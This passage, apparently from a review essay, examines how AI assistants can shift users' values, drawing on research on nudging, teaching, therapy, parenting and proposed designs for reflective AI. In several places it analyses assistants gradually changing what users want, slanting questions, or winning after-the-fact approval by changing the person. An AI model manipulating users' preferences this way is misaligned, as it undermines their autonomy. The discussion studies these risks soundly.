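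This specification would still get some cases wrong. It forbids the flattery that got Nadia into nursing, and a developer who thinks her happiness justified it will find the rule too strict. Raters might also mistake a fair reminder for a guilt trip. If Nadia's mother depends on her income, the assistant should say so, even though it will probably make Nadia feel guilty.

The comparison between clients detects an assistant that favours whoever pays, but not one that undervalues caring work in every conversation. The advisers' list can share that bias, and no list is complete. An assistant that mentions everything on the list could also overwhelm someone who needed two facts and some encouragement.

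Slow changes are the hardest to judge. Over a year, the assistant might follow every rule and still lead Nadia to care more about helping people and less about money, through the subjects that came up in their conversations. The survey would record the change, and the disclosure might not reverse it because she would be assessing that disclosure with her new values. An assistant that had helped her discover what she wanted could produce the same results as one that had gradually made her want something else.

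## Limits on influence in nudging, teaching, therapy and parenting

Nadia's assistant could gradually change what she cares about without breaking a rule. Governments, teachers, therapists and parents often change people too, frequently on purpose. Nudging, teaching, therapy and parenting each come with some idea of what gives people the right to do this and where they have to stop.

### Pension defaults

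In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding an option or making one much more expensive. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. A cafeteria nudges its customers if it puts fruit at eye level, but not if it bans cake. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler 2003) had already defended the policy behind nudging, which is paternalistic because it steers people towards what is good for them and libertarian because they remain free to refuse.

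Automatic pension enrolment is the standard example of a nudge. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American company where employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan until April 1998. The company then began enrolling new employees unless they opted out, putting 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. Among employees with 3 to 15 months' service, 86% of those hired under the new rule were saving in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired the year before. 61% of the new employees had both the default rate and the default fund, a combination only about 1% of earlier employees had chosen.

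The default also led some people to save less than they otherwise would have. Under it, 65% of new employees contributed 3% of pay. Madrian and Shea calculate that the figure would have been about 53% if the default had affected only people who wouldn't otherwise have saved. The other 12% of employees would probably have chosen a different rate without it, usually a higher one. Average contributions among savers fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%, largely because so many new savers joined at 3%. Averaged over all employees, including those who saved nothing, contributions still rose, from about 2.7% of pay (37% of 7.4) to 3.8% (86% of 4.4).

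The gain from automatic enrolment looks smaller in the long run. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms and estimate that it raises saving by 0.6% of income. People who had to sign up for themselves gradually caught up, and people who left a job cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts.

These employees may not have come to *want* anything different. Madrian and Shea attribute the result partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as advice, which would be a change of belief. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, compares nudged savers to the fox, who stops wanting these grapes but still likes summer fruit. Someone may commit next year's raise to her pension without becoming any more frugal. Bovens would call her preference genuine only if it fitted with her other preferences and lasted without the nudge. That can happen,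 since someone who keeps eating the cafeteria's fruit may come to like it.

### Better off by whose judgement

Thaler and Sunstein justify nudging on the grounds that it makes people better off, as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017) shows in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that this standard works well when people already know what they want. For example, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor's text messages help. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and the pictures on the packet finally get him to quit. Both men are glad of the nudge, which serves an aim they already had. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, 70% said yes, so there may be many people like Ted.

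The standard stops working when the nudge produces the judgement. Suppose Mary's employer enrols her by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If the default had been an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that instead. She is better off by her own judgement either way, so the standard gives no basis for choosing between the two defaults. Sunstein admits this but points out that the standard still rules out nudges whose results people dislike. That is a weak limit on anyone who can change what people like.

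For such cases he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. Madrian and Shea's figures show how a comparison with active choosers might work. Before automatic enrolment, the most common contribution was 6%, and savers put most of their money in shares. By that measure, 3% in a money market fund was a poor default. The comparison is imperfect because people who had signed up themselves were presumably keener on saving than the rest. It also requires people who haven't been nudged, and they get harder to find as a default spreads.

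### Control over one's own choices

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that a nudge can reduce people's autonomy while leaving them free. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes them as saying that freedom depends on which options people have, whereas autonomy depends on how far they control their own evaluation and deliberation. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives her staff a new option, but if she designs the enrolment form around their known weaknesses, she is pushing them, and what they do partly reflects her tactics. Hausman and Welch also think a government disrespects its citizens when it influences them by anything other than rational persuasion.

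They even consider a hidden influence more threatening in one way than a seat-belt law. A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine still makes a choice, though from fewer options. Someone who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message (supposing such messages worked) has lost some control over how he chooses.

In *The Ethics of Nudging*, Sunstein (2015) replies that objecting to nudging in general is pointless, because every choice is presented in some way and even the weather nudges people. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) adds that people keep their agency as long as they can still choose otherwise.

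Hausman and Welch accept that shaping people's choices is permissible when it is unavoidable. But they think it matters whether cake comes first in a cafeteria by accident or because somebody put it there to get people to eat it. This seems to be the main disagreement, and Sunstein's first reply doesn't settle it, because a cafeteria has to put its dishes in some order but doesn't have to choose that order for its effect on customers. It could shuffle the dishes every morning. Whether it should do so depends on how bad people's lunches would then be and how much people mind being steered.

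Thaler and Sunstein accept a limit on secrecy. Hansen and Jespersen, in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, identify it as John Rawls's publicity principle, which forbids a government to adopt a policy it wouldn't be willing to defend in public. Bovens thinks more is needed, because a government could announce that it was using subliminal messages, but nobody could spot a particular message. So he requires that a watchful person be able, in principle, to recognise each nudge when she meets it. For example, she can see that the fruit is at the front and work out why.

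Bovens doesn't require a sign explaining the fruit's placement, because he thinks nudges work best when people are unaware of them. He may be too pessimistic. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues told people about the default on a form for end-of-life care, and the default still affected their choices.

His other worry is that people whom governments constantly nudge may lose the ability to run their own lives. He treats this as an empirical question that would be very hard to test, since people's dependence on nudges might be the reason for the nudging rather than its result. Schubert (2015) has a similar concern about agency, by which he means people's capacity for the lifelong task of making themselves into the agents they are.

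### Average effects and personal nudges

How much this matters depends on how well nudges work. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. It also found moderate publication bias, meaning that successful trials were more likely to be published than failures. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for that bias and got 0.04. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that another team's correction gave −0.01.

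Maier and colleagues write that some nudges might still work despite an average effect near zero, because effects vary in nearly all categories (quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*). The Behavioral Scientist's *Bad news for nudges* notes that nudges to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, still had an effect of 0.12 after the correction. The research blog Data Colada argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless.

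Better evidence comes from trials that nobody selected for publication. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos collected all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", which test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Most of the units' nudges were changes such as reworded letters, and few changed a default. So the typical nudge probably has a small effect, while a default on something people find tedious, such as a pension form, can have a large effect at first.

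The average also applies only when everyone gets the same nudge. Suppose a warning makes half of a company's employees 10 percentage points more likely to save and the other half 10 points less likely. Sending it to everyone would have no effect on average. If the company could identify the employees who respond well and sent the warning only to them, the overall saving rate would rise by 5 points.

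Karen Yeung's *'Hypernudge'* (2017) describes systems that can do this. Unlike a speed bump, which stays in place and is the same for every driver, a system that runs on personal data can repeatedly rearrange each person's options, based on what that person did last time and on data from other people. It also sends information about each person back to its designers. Bovens's watchful person would have no fixed arrangement to inspect, because her neighbour sees a different screen and her own will have changed by tomorrow. It is less clear how much stronger these nudges are in practice, since personalisation mattered less than facts in Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbot experiments.

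### Teaching and indoctrination

A seven-year-old can't give informed consent to learning to read. Schools teach her anyway, because she needs the skill before she can judge its value, and because it will leave her better able to judge things for herself. The usual limit on teaching is that it mustn't become indoctrination. Philosophers of education have disagreed since the 1960s about what that is:

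- *Aim.* John White described indoctrination as trying to get someone to believe something in such a way that nothing will shake the belief. This leaves out the teacher who sincerely wants open-minded pupils and produces closed-minded ones.
- *Method.* Indoctrinators drill their pupils, hide objections and punish doubt. But good teachers drill multiplication tables, and small children have to accept many things before they can follow the reasons.
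- *Content.* Antony Flew thought that indoctrination involved doctrines that are false or that nobody knows to be true. Yet a teacher could also instil the theory of evolution as a dogma, and could teach about a religion without indoctrinating anyone.
- *Result.* The pupil ends up holding the belief regardless of the evidence. This comes closest to what is bad about indoctrination, though some pupils will become dogmatic however well they are taught.

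The formal model couldn't distinguish the pupil who learned to love history from the one who joined a cult, but looking at the result of the influence would help. The two might respond differently to a good objection, since the history pupil should be able to change her mind about a battle or a king when someone shows her better evidence.

Values are harder to teach than history, because reasonable people disagree about them. If nobody can show that a moral standard is justified, a teacher who gets children to believe in it seems to be indoctrinating them. In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), Michael Hand argues that this isn't true of every standard:

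1. To indoctrinate people is to give them beliefs that they don't hold on the basis of evidence and argument.
2. People who live together are roughly equal in power, have limited sympathy for one another and don't have enough of everything to go round. Without shared standards, they will tend to fight and fail to cooperate.
3. This gives everyone a good reason to accept some basic standards, such as not killing, stealing or lying, keeping promises, treating people fairly and helping those in need.
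4. A teacher can explain that reason to pupils, so she can aim to convince them of these standards without indoctrinating them.
5. On moral questions where the arguments are unsettled, she should help pupils examine the arguments without steering them to an answer.

The second and third steps are plausible but don't settle very much. A group needs some rule against lying, but it could probably survive whether or not that rule permits white lies. The argument also doesn't establish how much people owe to animals or to foreigners they will never need to cooperate with. So a teacher who follows Hand can teach firmly that lying is generally wrong, but must avoid promoting a view on most of the moral questions adults argue about.

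Hand also allows adults to train small children with praise and punishment, on the grounds that this forms habits and feelings, not beliefs. That distinction seems hard to maintain, because a child who feels guilty whenever she lies will probably come to believe that lying is wrong, even if no one has told her why.

### Therapists and their clients' values

Most adults in therapy have chosen it, often because they want to change, but they may not expect to end up with their therapist's values. David Rosenthal's *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy* (1955) compared 12 patients' answers to questions about sex, aggression and authority before and after treatment. The patients who improved most tended to move towards their therapists' views, and those who didn't improve tended to move away.

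Twelve patients is a tiny sample, but later studies often found a similar link. It showed up most reliably when the therapists themselves rated the improvement, which is a problem because a therapist may see a patient who has adopted his views as healthier. The change in values could also be part of the recovery. Someone who is no longer depressed may care more about work and friendship, which her therapist may also value.

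Professional codes for counsellors and psychologists permit a good deal of influence and don't guarantee that a client's values will stay the same, but they forbid certain uses of that influence. Under the American Counseling Association's 2014 code, counsellors must be aware of their own values and avoid imposing them on clients, and they can't refer a client elsewhere merely because their values conflict. The American Psychological Association's code requires psychologists to obtain informed consent and to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, isn't likely to benefit or is being harmed by it.

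In motivational interviewing, a counselling method that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, whether the counsellor should steer depends on the decision. With a heavy drinker who is in two minds about stopping, the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change and spends more time on those than on the reasons for carrying on. With someone deciding whether to donate a kidney or have a child, Miller and Rollnick recommend that the counsellor try to stay neutral and give both sides equal attention.

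Equal attention can still affect the outcome. Miller and Gary Rose (2015) reviewed studies of this even-handed approach and concluded that it tends to weaken undecided people's commitment to change. Neutrality is also hard to maintain. In 1966 Charles Truax analysed recordings from a long case of Carl Rogers, the psychologist best known for not directing his clients. Rogers responded more warmly to some kinds of statement than to others, and the client came to make most of those kinds more often. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues told to stay neutral had a similar problem. Perhaps the most anyone can promise is to treat the options evenly and check the results.

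### Parents and an open future

Parents influence people who never agreed to it, can't leave and have hardly any values to consult at first. Someone has to bring children up, so the question is how far parents may go. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg says that some of children's rights are held in trust until they are adults. A child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate her right to choose by closing off the options before she is old enough to use them. Rosa's parents did this when they kept her at home while her brothers went to school.

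Feinberg discusses the Amish parents who took their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. The US Supreme Court upheld their right to do so in 1972. He argues that an education that prepares a child for only one way of life permanently closes off the others. He wants children to reach adulthood with as many opportunities open as possible.

Claudia Mills replied in 2003 that no upbringing can keep every option open, because pursuing some opportunities means giving up others. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day might become a soloist but will miss a lot of football, while one who tries everything will never be a soloist. Counting options also doesn't show which ones matter. Feinberg's idea is easier to defend as a minimum requirement that a child grow up able to question the life her parents gave her and to leave it.

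In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), Matthew Clayton compares parents to the state. Citizens don't choose to live under their government's power, and many liberals think the government should therefore act only on principles that people of different religions and outlooks could all accept. Children don't choose to live under their parents' power either. Clayton concludes that parents should teach children to treat others justly but shouldn't enrol them in a religion, or any other disputed view of how to live, before they can decide for themselves. On this view, baptising a baby is wrong even if she later has every chance to leave the church.

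In *Family Values* (2014), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift agree that parents have no right to shape a child's values just because they want to. But they argue that children need a close, loving relationship with their parents, and that a mother who hid everything she cared about couldn't provide one. She may take her daughter to church as part of sharing her life, as long as the daughter also learns to make up her own mind.

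Clayton could answer that a mother can tell her daughter honestly what she believes without enrolling her in the faith. She can, but his rule might not change much in practice, because a six-year-old who sees her mother pray every night is likely to pick up the habit even if she is never baptized. Brighouse and Swift's condition about the daughter's later independence also applies to this kind of influence, so it is the more useful limit.

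### How an AI assistant compares

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant should follow the norms of its role, as a doctor or a teacher does. But those norms work partly because of the arrangements around the people who follow them:

| | Consent | Competence | Accountability | An end to it | Rival influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government nudges | At most through elections | Varies, and trials can check it | Voters, courts, the press | People can opt out, but the policy may last for decades | Advertisers, employers, family |
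| Teaching | From the law or parents, on the child's behalf | Training and qualifications | Schools, inspectors, parents | Pupils change teachers and leave | Home, friends, other teachers |
| Therapy | From the client, who can stop | Training and, in many places, a licence | Professional bodies and courts | The codes require one | The rest of the client's life |
| Parenting | None from the child | No test | Courts, mostly in serious cases | The child grows up | School, relatives, friends |
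| AI assistant | To using it, seldom to a change in values | Wide knowledge, with no licence for this role | Mainly its developer, with some law | None built in | Depends how much else the user relies on |

An assistant looks most like a therapist in terms of consent, because adults choose to use it. The resemblance is limited, since someone who uses it to plan her dinners hasn't asked for help rethinking her life. Yeung doubts that notices and consent forms can protect people from systems that keep adapting to them. If Alice accepted new terms of service, that would be very poor evidence that she wants to care less about her health.

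AI assistants' competence is more mixed. A good assistant has broader factual knowledge than most teachers or doctors, but that doesn't ensure it can judge whether a change would be good for a particular person. Illinois decided in 2025 not to rely on that judgement in therapy. Its law forbids AI systems to provide therapy, though licensed therapists may use them for supporting tasks such as keeping records.

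In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argues that online companies that collect personal data should owe their users some duty of loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do, because in each case people hand over sensitive information, depend on the service and can't easily check how well it serves them. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to its users if its profits depend on keeping their attention, and that its managers already owe duties to shareholders. The objection is strongest for an assistant funded by advertising. Subscriptions reduce the conflict, but the company still earns more if people stay subscribed.

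Political accountability might help make some influence acceptable. *The Power to Nudge* examines the objection that nudging gives governments a power over citizens that neither individuals nor voters can control. It argues that nudging is acceptable when it is transparent and under democratic control, and that public nudges can help contain uncontrolled nudging by companies. An assistant's users can complain or switch to another product, but they can't vote out the people who decide how it talks to them.

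The largest difference from an AI assistant may be that therapy and teaching end. Clients leave when therapy has succeeded, and pupils move on to a new teacher each summer. Use of an assistant has no such ending unless its developer or user arranges one, so a small influence has more time to add up.

How much other people limit an assistant's influence depends on the user. Nadia has colleagues, a mother and perhaps a nurse she can spend a week with, and any of them might tell her that her assistant is wrong about nursing. But if she then asks the assistant about their advice, its answer may influence what she makes of it.

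## Designing AI that helps people reflect on their values

Schools and therapists have rules about how they may influence people, and these rules mostly don't specify what anyone should end up wanting. Developers could judge an assistant similarly, by how people form preferences while using it rather than by which preferences they end up with. Suppose two accountants decide to become nurses after talking to the same assistant. One learned what the job involves and spent a week on a ward, while the other never heard about the night shifts because the assistant left them out. A developer who looked only at their final preferences would miss that the assistant served the second accountant badly.

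### Constructive Alignment and its five conditions

Kanwal and Tran turn this idea into a control problem, in which a system has to act well while the person it acts on keeps changing. They divide the person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that are means to something else, long-term commitments that are part of the person's identity, and abstract values. For example, Alice might want a burger, aim to eat less salt, think of herself as someone who looks after her body, and value health.

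At each step t, the model tracks the outside world x, her preferences θ and her beliefs b. The system's action a and the design of the interaction m affect all three:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

A DR-MDP combines a person's beliefs and preferences into a single cognitive state. Separating them lets a designer require that the person's beliefs be accurate without requiring any particular preferences.

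The system then aims for the person's well-being over the whole period, using only policies that meet five conditions. The approach therefore judges outcomes as well as process. The system has to estimate objective flourishing, which Kanwal and Tran count as part of well-being.

| Condition | What it requires | How developers might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers don't stay in conflict | Compare how each layer ranks the same options |
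| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, the person wouldn't rather things had gone differently | Ask her at the end of the period |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | Compare her with similar people using a baseline system |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences don't grow | Score her predictions against what happens |
| Empowerment | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | Check how much her actions still affect what happens |

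Inner coherence is easy to calculate. If Alice craves a burger most, then soup, then salad, but her health goal favors soup, then salad, then a burger, the two rankings differ on two of the three pairs. An assistant could remove the conflict by helping her enjoy soup, but talking her out of the health goal would improve the measure just as much. Kanwal and Tran seem to prefer changing the lower layer. In their example, someone works long hours to support a family, the hours harm the family, and the remedy is to rethink the work. But their formula doesn't include that preference. It also adds up all the conflict a person experiences, regardless of who caused it, so an assistant could fail the condition by doing nothing if its user was already conflicted.

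A system can get a person's reflective endorsement by changing the person, as it can with any approval given after the fact. The other conditions are supposed to prevent this, and in Bob's case they do. Conspiracy theories make his beliefs less accurate, so epistemic integrity rules out converting him even if he ends up delighted. It doesn't rule out Diana's trainer, who can get her off the couch without misleading her. This improves on the formal model, in which the two cases were identical, but it works only when a change depends on a factual error. Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from this condition, so a feed could make Bob care less about strangers without violating it, as long as it showed him nothing false.

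One way to measure factual error is the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the result, where lower is better. Suppose Nadia, the accountant who is thinking of becoming a nurse, believes she has a 90% chance of finding a nursing job near home, but only 60% of people like her find one. Her expected score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If her assistant convinces her of the true figure, her expected score falls to 0.24. However, the condition applies to every relevant belief at every step, so taken literally, it would forbid a tutor to start with a useful simplification.

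The limit on influence can also miss large changes in a person's preferences, because it compares their *expected* preferences under the system with those under the baseline. If a feed is equally likely to move Alice far to the left or far to the right, the average could stay the same, and the formula would record no influence.

The conditions can also conflict. Rosa, who never went to school, has no interest in the evening class in her village. If an assistant encouraged her to visit, she might begin to want to read while still feeling that school isn't for women like her. This would be a new inner conflict, and if she joined the class and loved it, the change in her might exceed the influence budget. But the visit would also give her more options, and she might later be very glad she went. Whether the assistant may suggest the visit depends on how much conflict and change the developers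 allow.

Kanwal and Tran leave those limits open and say that their five conditions are one possible set. They call the conditions meta-preferences, but the conditions are limits set by the designers, which the user may not share. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences are already causing harm, as in addiction.

### Three designs for the same decision

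The conditions don't determine what an assistant should say to someone. Suppose Nadia's mother depends on her income, and Nadia asks whether it would be wrong to retrain.

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software that applies the user's own principles. It is meant for people who know what they care about but lack the time or information to act on it, such as a shopper who wants eggs from well-treated hens. The user states her principles, or the software works them out by asking her about cases. The software then gathers the facts and ranks her options.

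Nadia tells the adviser that supporting her mother matters most to her and useful work comes second. It checks the course fees, her savings and her mother's rent, and replies, "By your ranking, the part-time course fits best. The full-time one would leave you unable to pay your mother's rent from March." If she had put useful work first, it might have recommended the full-time course. Nadia can see and change the principle that produced the advice.

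Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this leaves Nadia too passive. She only has to accept or reject the result, and the software doesn't encourage her to question her ranking. Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to prompt that questioning. For example, a utilitarian whose adviser tells him to give away half his income might settle on a third of it, or give up utilitarianism. But advice that fits Nadia's assumptions won't surprise her. If she ranks salary highly only because everyone at her firm does, the adviser will tell her to stay, and she will find this sensible.

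Lara and Deckers propose software that questions the user. The user answers first and makes the final decision. In between, the software tests the user's facts, definitions and logic, and warns them if tiredness or hunger may be affecting their judgement. Suppose Nadia says that a good daughter wouldn't take a pay cut while her mother needs her. The software asks, "Would you say the same of a good son?" When she hesitates, it asks whether her mother has said what she wants. It doesn't recommend anything. Lara argues in a later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), that such technology should increase people's capacity to decide for themselves instead of directly influencing their behaviour.

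These questions also rest on assumptions. If a user defends one judgement by appealing to everyone's happiness and another by appealing to respect for persons, Lara and Deckers want the software to ask for a further principle that reconciles them. Many thoughtful people doubt that there is one. A user who goes along with the request may make her views tidier without improving them.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an interview that was designed to find out which values an AI should act on and that also gets people to reflect. The paper defines values by what people pay attention to when they choose, leaving out anything that is merely a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend may look for one that is open and suits an intimate conversation, but only the wish for intimacy reflects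 a value.

Nadia tells the AI interviewer that family comes first. Because this is a slogan, the interviewer asks, "When did you last put your family first, and what did you pay attention to?" She remembers sitting with her father in hospital and noticing when he wanted company and when he wanted to be left alone. The interviewer writes this up as a short "values card" and asks her to correct it. She may realise that good nurses pay attention to the same things, though realising this won't help her pay her mother's rent.

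### What a trial of the interview found

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the interview on a representative sample of 500 Americans. Participants said what ChatGPT should consider when answering one of three difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed them and produced a card for 97%. Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers linked the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links.

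The process typically took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position, with some other values ranked as wiser. Participants also reported a clearer idea of what was important to them.

These results are encouraging, but they are self-reported and don't show whether anyone made a better decision or still agreed with their card a month later. Klingefjord and colleagues also recruited participants through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, so the trial can't show whether anyone would use the interview without being paid, let alone keep using it.

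The experiment by Rahman and colleagues is a better test of what happens to people's values. Its neutral chatbots were close to what Lara and Deckers want, but still briefly moved people towards personal ambition.

### The assistant picks the questions

An assistant that chooses which questions to ask can steer someone's reflection without giving any advice. In one interview from the trial, for example, a participant began by saying that life is sacred to God and that abortion is murder. The chatbot asked about her own experiences and what she had paid attention to, then offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted this for Christians but said she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot explained that the card was only about her own values and asked whether she was satisfied,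 and she said no. When it narrowed the question to her own conversations with ChatGPT, she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. The card mentioned neither her condition nor her belief that life is sacred.

Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success because it got past an ideological statement to something more personal. It may have done so, but a belief that life is sacred looks like a value even by their definition, since she wants to honour it. In the finished graph, a value called "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses personal conscience, ranked above hers. She had said that abortion is murder, yet she contributed to a graph that supports leaving such decisions to conscience.

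The stories could steer people too. The researchers designed them to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the results. They could test for steering by giving some participants stories in which the change runs the other way. If most people also thought it wise to return to the earlier value, their votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

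Friends and therapists also choose their questions, and counsellors who use motivational interviewing sometimes choose theirs to encourage a particular change. So the objection isn't a reason to avoid reflecting with an AI. But a popular assistant could ask millions of people the same slanted question, far more than a friend could influence. Developers could measure the slant by randomly assigning people different sets of reasonable questions. If 60 of 100 people in Nadia's position favour nursing after one set and 40 of 100 after another, the questions probably account for much of the difference.

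One reply is to show people rival views. *AI moral enhancement* proposes a set of AI interlocutors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. Nadia might hear a Confucian case for duty to parents and then a Stoic one for not worrying about what she can't control. An older teaching program that Lara and Deckers describe used the real case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted his doctors to stop treating him. It showed users interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and kept asking whether the doctors should do as he wished. Repeating the question lets users notice when their answer changes and what they had just heard. But someone still has to choose the speakers and their order, and if the same language model plays every tradition, the speakers may all share its biases.

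Users could also choose which topics the assistant questions them about. Nadia might tell it to ask about money but not about her mother. This protects her from unwanted pressure, but it also leaves her blind spots unexamined, and her mother may be the subject she needs to think about.

Delaying a decision takes little effort and would deal with some effects. The shift towards ambition that Rahman and colleagues found had almost disappeared within half an hour, so it would have passed if an assistant had persuaded the person to sleep on the decision. But the changes that Teng and colleagues found in moral judgements were still there two weeks later. A night's delay also does little about an influence that builds up over a year, because the person will still have the altered values the next morning.

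Other people can catch what the user misses. Nadia could show a friend the conversation and ask which questions were missing. But the friend might use the same assistant and find its questions normal. Other people can also be the source of the pressure. If Rosa had to discuss the evening class with her husband's family, they might stop her.

### When people only want the task done

Someone buying a train ticket rarely wants to discuss why she travels. If an assistant asked her a 30-second question about her values for each of 20 tasks a day, the questions would take about 60 hours a year. Kanwal and Tran agree that systems with little lasting influence don't need this much care, and that the requirements should grow with a system's influence.

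Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser can save time by asking once whether a user cares about animal welfare and applying the answer to every restaurant it suggests. But never asking again may lead to reward lock-in. Training on users' ratings could also discourage an assistant from asking, since *CharacterFlywheel* reports that people tend not to reward clarifying questions.

One compromise is to let users ask for reflection when they want it. This avoids wasting their time, but people whose preferences are changing gradually may not notice the change. An assistant could therefore also raise a question before a choice that is hard to reverse, or when a pattern of small choices has changed. If Alice went from eating one burger a month to three a week, answering a single question about it would take her a few seconds. She could decide in advance which changes she wants to hear about, though she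 may leave out some that she would later regret.

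## When AI shapes the shared values it is aligned to

Alice can tell her assistant which changes in her own habits to ask about. She has much less control over how developers decide what assistants in general should do, because they look to the values of whole populations. They learn about these values from surveys, user ratings, public consultations and the text that people write. For example, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. OpenAI compared the answers with its Model Spec, which describes the behavior it wants from its models, and changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements.

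This creates a circularity:

1. Developers take an AI system's aims from what people say and write.
2. The system affects what its users say and write, and perhaps what they value.
3. Developers use the new answers, ratings and text to set the aims of the next system.
4. So the next system's aims partly reflect the effects of the last one.
5. So a close match between a system and public opinion doesn't show that the system has adapted to people. People may have adapted to it.

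Suppose a developer asks the public how AI assistants should handle personal data. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports a survey with a similar question, about data that drones collect. People asked for deletion in 29.6% of their answers, while language models did in 11.1% of theirs. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants from a popular online platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. If 34% of the developer's respondents had a model write the whole answer, about 23% of all the answers would ask for deletion instead of 30%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

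The developer concludes that deletion matters less than it had thought, so its next assistant keeps people's data unless they object. After a few years, users find this normal and fewer want deletion. The change shows up in the next survey, even in answers people write themselves, and in the public text that later models learn from. The first half of this loop uses measured figures, but the second half, in which a default changes what people want, is a guess.

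### Assistants that keep a record of the past

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published in July 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model a society that keeps changing while everyone in it has a personal assistant. For one user, say Nadia, the model contains:

- V, her values, such as how much weight she gives to caring for older relatives;
- M, her assistant's record of those values;
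- E, the environment, meaning the values that would serve her best in present conditions, which might move towards more care as the population ages;
- α, the alignment strength, which is how strongly the assistant pulls her values towards its record;
- λ, the learning rate, which is the share of the gap between V and M that the assistant closes at each step;
- w, the human learning weight, which is the share of the gap between V and E that she would close at each step by herself.

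The two main equations are

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The full version adds some random exploration and a pull towards the values of the people she knows.

Suppose E moves by 0.002 per step, λ is 0.1 and w is 0.05. In the long run, V and M move as fast as E. For the assistant, this means that 0.1 × (V − M) = 0.002, so its record stays 0.02 behind Nadia. Her own learning has to supply her 0.002 of movement and also overcome the assistant's pull of 0.02α. So 0.05 × lag = 0.002 + 0.02α, which gives a lag of 0.04 + 0.4α:

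| Alignment strength | Nadia's lag behind E | The same lag in steps | Gap between Nadia and her assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 0.02 |

Nadia sees no warning, because the gap in the last column never changes. In the model, people judge an assistant by how well its record fits their values, and under the default settings they use it with probability exp(−5 × gap²). With a gap of 0.02, that probability is 99.8%, whether she is 20 steps behind or 120.

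Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes. They moved E by 0.8 and counted the steps until people's average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Utility depends on how well people's values and their assistants' records fit E. Recovery took longer as alignment strength rose, and much longer when alignment strength was above 0.25 and the learning rate was below 0.1. After a shock of 1.5, a population with an alignment strength of 0.1 recovered quickly, but one with a strength of 0.5 was still far from E when the run ended at 150 steps, and its members still relied on their assistants.

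The researchers connect this with value lock-in, in which a society's values become fixed or much slower to change. In their model, the values still change, but slowly. They prove that the system always settles, and if E stops moving, it settles at E. With the weights above, their equations imply that a single user's distance from E eventually halves about every 14 steps without any pull, every 32 steps with a pull of strength 0.1 and every 89 steps with a pull of strength 0.5. A run of 150 steps is too short to distinguish slow recovery from no recovery.

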